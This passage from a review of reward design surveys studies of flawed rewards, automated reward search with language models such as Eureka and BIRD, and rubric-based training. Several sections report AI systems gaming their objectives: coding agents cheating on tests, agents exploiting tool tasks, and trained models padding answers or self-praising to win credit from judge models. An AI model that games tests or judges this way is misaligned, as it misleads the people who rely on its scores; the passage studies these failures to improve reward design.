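Later work found the same dependence in harder tasks. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft. They paired each of three algorithm settings with each of three reward weights and tried 10,000 combinations of values per pair. The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, the best weight for speed depended on them less, and the best weight for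 tilting hardly at all. So a designer who changes the algorithm may have to retune some parts of the reward and can leave others alone.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk using a reward that people had tuned for PPO. The reward produced a natural walk with PPO, but with a different algorithm, FastTD3, it produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth walk, but with them PPO learned slowly and produced a walk too slow to be useful. Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye and suggest that total reward, the usual score, may not show whether a policy is usable.

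Rule learning has a close parallel. Metagol failed three of Evans and Grefenstette's 20 tasks: deciding whether two people are related, whether two points in a network are connected, and whether a point lies on a loop. The recursive metarule for chaining links works well on a row of points. But suppose a, b and c form a ring, with links from a to b, b to c and c to a, and a fourth point, d, has no links. Metagol works backwards from the claim to be proved. To show that a path leads from a to d, it looks for one from b to d, then from c to d, then from a to d again, and so on without end.

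∂ILP works forwards, starting with the known links and adding whatever follows from them. A ring of three points has only nine possible pairs, so ∂ILP soon has nothing left to add. It solved all three tasks in every one of 200 runs. The definition that the metarule expresses is correct on a ring as well as on a row. Like the reward for the humanoid, the metarule fails only when combined with a particular solving method, and a designer who had tested it only on data without loops would not have seen the failure.

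### When the learner gets better

Improving the learner can also break a design. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on these rewards and scored the agents on the true ones.

In one task, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true goal includes short journeys for everyone, but the flawed reward uses average speed instead. Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one more car joining would slow them all to 28. The average speed is 28 if the car joins and 600/21, or about 28.6, if it stops on the ramp, so the agent earns more reward by leaving its passengers stuck. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car, and the true score fell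 sharply.

True performance dropped in five of the nine cases as networks grew, and in four of them the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions*, and they are worrying because tests on a small model don't predict them. The flawed reward was often well correlated with the true one, so a high correlation isn't enough to show that a reward is safe. The flawed rewards in the other four cases did no such harm, and one of the five harmful cases depends on a debatable choice, since it treats the cost of diabetes care as the true goal and the patient's health risk as the flawed substitute.

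Results differ for language models. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse coding agents do on hidden tests than on the tests they can see. It reports smaller gaps for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating became rarer as Anthropic's reasoning models improved, but that o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often on ambiguous problems. It also raises the possibility that cheating has moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

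These results contradict Pan and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the flawed reward itself, while the coding benchmarks test finished models that developers have also trained to follow instructions. A comparison within one model family suggests that the training matters. In tasks involving tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded no exploits for Claude Opus 4.5 and exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

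The problem can also appear without training on a flawed reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in small grid worlds without training them on the task. The models scored well on the visible reward but worse on hidden safety goals.

### Is hand design to blame?

Learners with little built-in knowledge also fail outside their training conditions. Joel Grus's neural network, which was not tailored to Fizz-Buzz, failed outside its training range, where ∂ILP's rule still worked. A defender of hand design can therefore argue that brittleness is a general weakness of machine learning, and that the right built-in knowledge is one of the few known ways to fix it.

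Robot experiments that vary how dense the reward is give this reply some support. *SA-VLA* (2026) trained a robot-control model with sparse and with dense rewards and tested both under changes in spatial layout. The dense reward led to faster and steadier learning, and its advantage held even without further training in the new layouts. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) suggests the opposite. Agents trained only on dense rewards kept behaving erratically after they seemed to have finished learning, which the paper takes as a sign that they would cope badly with change. Agents that began with sparse rewards and then switched to dense ones were steadier. The content of a reward probably matters more than its density. The dense reward in *SA-VLA* follows the robot's spatial progress, and moving closer to an object is useful wherever the object is.

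In Hungry Thirsty, we can tell a bad reward from a limited learner. Value iteration finds a new near-optimal policy for each layout, so if that policy does badly on the task metric, the reward is at fault. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid in the easy layout and 14 in the hardest, so at least 11 failed only because the distance changed. The sparse reward is valid in every layout by definition, so these failures came from the shaping that people had added.

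The other kind of failure can also occur in this world. The agent observes its own position and whether it is hungry or thirsty, but not where the food is. If someone moves the food after training, the agent will walk to the old corner, even if it learned from a perfect reward. Retraining fixes this failure, whereas retraining on an invalid reward produces another agent that never eats. This is a good practical reason to distinguish the two failures. It also means the defenders are right about brittleness in general, but wrong if they conclude that hand-written rewards add no brittleness of their own.

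### Reading a reward as evidence

If designers write rewards with particular conditions in mind, an agent could take those conditions into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world:

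P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the paper's example, a robot crosses a map to reach a target. The designer wants it to take short routes and stay off the grass, but forgets about lava, and the training map has none. A true reward that heavily punishes lava would therefore have led to the same behaviour in training as one that ignores it. Since the written reward gives no reason to prefer either, the robot remains uncertain about the value of lava.

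To act on this, the robot considers a sample of possible true rewards and picks the route that does best in the worst case. Suppose each square of dirt carries a penalty of 0.1, and the robot can either cross three squares of dirt and one of lava or go round over eight squares of dirt. If it takes literally a reward that ignores lava, it picks the short route, because the penalty is 0.3 rather than 0.8. If the sample also includes rewards with a penalty of 5 for lava, the short route's penalty could be 5.3, so the robot goes round.

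When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of ground, this method reliably kept it out of lava that it entered when it took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. It did much worse when the written reward depended on a classifier trained on grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

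Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Their rewards were simple weighted sums. The method has to solve many planning problems to work out what each possible reward would have led to. It also needs to know the conditions the designer had in mind. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, someone would have to tell the agent that a participant had been thinking of adjacent corners.

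### Showing designers where the reward fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the designer reduce the uncertainty about the true reward, instead of making the agent cautious. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few situations. A program keeps a collection of possible true rewards consistent with it, searches for a new situation that would best narrow them down, and prompts the designer for a reward that works there too. Each new reward narrows the collection further.

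He and Dragan tested this on a simplified self-driving car that had to merge into the left lane, using a reward with six weighted terms. For comparison, they also chose situations at random, or by a difficulty score that counted how close other cars and traffic cones were. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution took part, and the study produced 36 reward designs over four rounds. They counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Rewards designed with the program's situations led to the fewest violations on average.

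Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the current reward led to a crash on a road with only two other cars. In others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them. But the program can only propose situations that its simulator can produce. If the simulator has no lava, the program will never ask the designer about it, and the cautious robot would be safer.

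A simpler aid is to give designers a score for how well a reward agrees with people's preferences between examples of behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested such a score with 11 people in Hungry Thirsty. With the score, their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies rose by 41%. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), found that the score also helped people write rewards for a simulated spacecraft landing, though they still went through about 40 versions.

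*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to correct the reward itself. The method trains an agent on the flawed reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On tasks from Pan and colleagues' study and a small grid world, it matched or beat every rival method within the allowed number of comparisons. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with inconsistent human judges. Agents could train for longer on the repaired reward without getting worse in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task longer training eventually reduced true performance again.

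## Can the design work be automated?

Tools that repair a reward or warn its designer about a flaw still need a person to write the first version. A more ambitious approach has a computer search for the reward or the language bias, much as a learner searches for a policy or a rule. Whether this removes the need to specify these by hand or only moves it depends on what people must supply before the search can start.

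### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated reward design as a search problem. It requires a learning agent, a set of reward functions the agent could use, a range of environments, and a *fitness function* F, which scores the agent's whole lifetime and does the job of the task metric. The optimal reward is

r* = the reward r that gives the highest average F(h)

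where h is the history of the agent learning from r in a randomly chosen environment. The agent only ever tries to maximise r. The designer uses F to compare the agents that different rewards produce.

They tested the idea on Hungry Thirsty, using a 36-square grid with food and water in random corners, and counted hunger-free steps as fitness. They tried 3,240 of the four-number reward functions and ran each agent for 75,000 steps. The sparse reward did very poorly, although it copies the fitness function exactly. The search found the dense reward described earlier, which penalizes a hungry agent an extra 0.04 per step for also being thirsty. Only a narrow range of penalties around that figure beat the best rewards that ignored thirst. Some other rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

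In another experiment, two boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so every agent's fitness was zero until then. The search covered 54,000 rewards and found one that penalized opening a box less than doing nothing. Agents with this reward had already learned to open boxes when the food arrived.

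Singh and colleagues still chose the fitness function and the environments. They also kept the search small by letting rewards depend on hunger and thirst but not on the agent's position. Hunger and thirst have four combinations, so with nine possible reward values for each combination, there are 6,561 possible reward functions. Adding one more yes-or-no feature would double the combinations to eight and raise the total to about 43 million.

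Some automatic methods need much more from people. One method in Devidze's thesis assumes an expert who already has the optimal policy and its value function, and uses them to compute rewards that teach an agent the policy quickly. This automates writing the reward but requires the solution as an input. Another method in the thesis needs no expert, because the agent adjusts its own reward as it learns and gets bonuses for exploring.

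### How Eureka writes a reward

Language models made it practical to search over rewards written as ordinary code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward that runs.
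4. A fitness function supplied with the task scores the policies.
5. GPT-4 receives the code of the best reward, along with figures showing how each of its terms and the fitness score changed during training.
6. It writes 16 revised rewards, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

They ran the whole search five times per task, so one task could require training 400 policies.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4's first reward added a term for the angle to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revised version, with simpler names, was:

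```
closeness = exp(-10 * distance)
reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

If distances are in metres, closeness is 0.61 at 5 cm and 0.14 at 20 cm. GPT-4 corrected the direction of one term, added a penalty for spinning too fast and chose three weights. A human designer would normally do all of this by trial and error.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert-written rewards supplied with the benchmarks on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But it also had the advantage of choosing from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that decided the comparison. The number of rewards the experts tried is unknown.

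People still contributed a good deal to the most impressive results. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, Ma and colleagues split the task into two stages, first turning the pen to random positions and then following a spinning pattern. A hand trained on the full pattern from the start never completed a spin. When they started Eureka from a human-written reward, the result was better than either the human reward or Eureka alone on every task they tried. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

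In another Eureka experiment, a person described what was wrong with a humanoid's running, and GPT-4 received those comments instead of the fitness figures. The resulting run was slightly slower than the one Eureka had found using the fitness function, but most of 20 viewers preferred it. The person had asked for a safer, more stable gait, which the fitness function had not captured.

### Six methods under the same conditions

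Many variants of Eureka followed, but their developers tested them on different tasks, with different models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh that runs such methods in a common framework. The researchers compared six published methods on up to 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while the sixth, CARD, trained four.

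A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. Apart from that, no method consistently beat another.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices, one at a time, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version;
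- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking rewards by whether their policies completed the task;
- showing the model the previous four turns of its work.

The four did not include separate feedback on each term of the reward, though removing it had lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% in 2023. A newer model may need less help, or the tasks may explain the difference. Many of the other 26 results are inconclusive because there were only nine tasks, so some of those choices may still be useful.

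A small search over design choices produced a method that did better than the published ones. Starting from a method called RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method, ERA-U, and a variant called ERA-S ranked in the top two overall, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. When ERA-U searches for a reward, Claude judges the policies from video frames, without using the benchmark score. But the researchers used that hand-made score to choose among the 24 configurations, so it still shaped the method.

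Later rounds of a search added less than earlier ones. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the weights. In a test with 16 rewards per search, having the model write them all at once worked about as well on seven of ten tasks as having it revise them over several rounds. On the other three, it did worst.

The rewards also didn't get closer to the benchmarks' own, as measured by a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies. On the ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the distance grew significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task and shrank in only one. A reward's distance from the benchmark's own had almost no relation to how well its policy did. The search is therefore finding other ways to teach the tasks, which is a contribution.

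### High scores for bad behaviour

All of these searches depend on whatever evaluates the policies. To check the benchmark scores, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each robot completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the robot's behaviour looked. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

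| Benchmark | Tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Simple manipulation with a robot arm | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | Moving or balancing simple bodies | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | Helping a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The low figures at the bottom of the table have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher marks than the benchmark because the arm often looked to be in the right place when the camera couldn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The camera view is probably at fault there. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower marks than the benchmark, which is probably at fault because it rewards upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking.

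Of 67 learned policies for the two humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the target set for the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple control programs, one that made the humanoid hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the weakness was in the hand-written reward rather than the search, and a better search would exploit that weakness more efficiently.

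An Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study had only two raters, both co-authors, which is too few to measure what people in general would prefer. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They agreed fairly well on completion (0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). The correlations are also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.76 for Assistax. The humanoid result is stronger evidence, because 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the rocking program is easy to judge.

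Replacing the score with a model that watches video doesn't yet solve the problem. Claude's ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark as people's ratings, but for the best policies its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.23 for people. Its ratings therefore become less reliable as the search finds better policies. The researchers also found incorrect task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome, and they needed human inspection to discover the camera problem.

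### Language models that write a language bias

In rule learning, the corresponding step is to have a language model choose the predicates and restrictions that an ILP system needs. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2026) starts with written descriptions instead of logical facts. One model, the "actor", reads a few of them and proposes the predicates, argument types and limits that a user of Popper would normally set. A "critic" looks for missing or redundant predicates, and a program checks the syntax. After at most five rounds, another model translates all the descriptions into facts, and the ILP solver MAXSYNTH searches for rules.

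They tested this on two artificial tasks. In Shoes, the learner has to work out which shoes are suitable for business. In Zendo, which is based on a puzzle game, it has to find a hidden rule about the colours, sizes and positions of several pieces. The table shows the range of accuracy across the language models they tried.

| Method | Form of the answer | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | Program code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
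| HypoGeniC | A rule in English | 52–83% | 47–73% |
| Yang and colleagues | Logical rules | 88% | 77–81% |

The ILP method did best on Zendo, where the rules involve relations between pieces, and its results varied little from one language model to another. On Shoes, it scored at least seven points lower than a method that has a language model write code directly.

One reason may be how MAXSYNTH handles mislabelled examples. It minimises the size of the program plus the number of examples the program gets wrong. If dropping two conditions from a rule causes only one extra error, MAXSYNTH chooses the shorter rule. One of the true rules requires a business shoe to be black, leather, formal and expensive, while a learned rule given as an illustration requires only that it be formal and expensive.

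The experiment is a weak test of whether a model can replace the expert. The researchers generated each description from logical facts, using sentence templates that name every attribute, such as "black" or "leather". The actor could therefore take most of the predicates for Shoes directly from the descriptions. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made a similar complaint about BACON's two columns of numbers. The experiment also included no comparison with a bias written by an ILP expert. People still supplied the labelled examples, some principles of good design, and sample predicates from other tasks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test the method on messier, real text.

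### Rubrics as rewards

For language models, the hard cases are questions with no answer that a program can check, such as most requests for medical advice. Developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do, and have another model judge whether each answer does them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of 7 to 20 items for each question. One version of their reward is

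r = (total weight of the items satisfied) / (total weight of all items)

They set the weights by hand: 1 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Suppose a rubric has two essential items and one of each other kind, so the weights add up to 3.9. An answer that misses only one essential item scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and one that misses only the optional item scores 0.92. They found that these fixed weights could be brittle, and got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark.

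They trained a small model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors:

| What the judge used | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

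A model can evidently write a rubric about as well as a person if it has a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubric was hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer directly. Using one generic rubric for every question also did worse than using rubrics written for each question. So the model could take over writing the rubrics here, but someone or something still had to provide a good answer to each question.

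Checking such a system takes expert work too. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, doctors wrote criteria specific to each case, with 28 to 32 for most cases. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), HealthBench's data for checking judges contain 60,896 grades by physicians on 34 general criteria. But this work can be reused, which is often not true of a reward tuned for one robot.

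### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

A model that trains on a rubric can learn to exploit either the judge or the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. When an answer newly gained credit for a rubric item, they checked whether the whole panel rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit to an answer that met only part of an item.

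Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so adding material was usually the easiest way to gain marks. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The panel's models may share blind spots, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat each training run, but the difference between the two sets of preferences is too large to ignore.

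Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. A self-praising answer worth 0.3 would then beat an honest one worth 0.7. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. Training without the bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Features that already appeared often in good answers spread fastest. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words after 116 training steps and the bonus for self-praise after 478.

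One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out random rubric items at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. This can make individual items harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing penalty for long-windedness. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training starts, which comes closer to addressing the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

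### What people still specify

| | A model writes | People describe the task through | The evaluator is | The search budget is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rewards | Reward code | A simulator and a short description | A benchmark score or a model watching video | 40 policies per search in most BIRD runs, up to 400 per task in Eureka |
| Rule learning | Predicates and limits on rules | Labelled descriptions and design principles | The labels and the solver's cost formula | Up to five rounds of criticism, then the solver's search |
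| Rubric training | The rubric | Questions, usually with reference answers | A judge model and its instructions | 16 answers per question at each step in Gunjal and colleagues' training |

Automated search can take a lot of computing time. BIRD's 93 searches on the humanoid tasks took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on one GPU per search. Someone has to decide whether a task is worth that much computing and when to stop searching.

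Moving the work from the reward to the evaluator can still be an improvement. A test of whether a robot has pressed a button contains much less of the solution than a reward for each stage of the movement. Designers can also rerun an automatic search when the robot or the learning algorithm changes, which would help with the brittleness of hand-tuned rewards. Both advantages depend on getting the evaluator right, which is harder for a humanoid's walk or a medical answer than for a button press.

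To show that the burden had shrunk, researchers would have to count the hours spent on the evaluator as well as on the reward. Suppose a reward used to take 20 hours and its evaluator two, and automation cuts the reward to one hour but the evaluator now takes 15 because the search keeps exploiting it. The total falls by only six hours, although the reward takes 19 fewer. Researchers should also count the time spent writing the task description, watching videos and correcting mistakes. They should use new tasks, since BIRD's tasks came with scores and simulators that other people had built, and may have been in the language model's training data.

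To test whether automation reduces design work or only moves it elsewhere, one group of designers could use a system like Eureka while another writes rewards by hand, with the same evaluator and the same number of trained policies. A third condition should take a person's first draft and automatically tune only its weights, because that is mostly what the later rounds of these searches seem to do. Outsiders would then judge the finished policies blind. Automation would have reduced the work if the group using it produced equally good behaviour in fewer hours and needed less new evaluation work with each further task.
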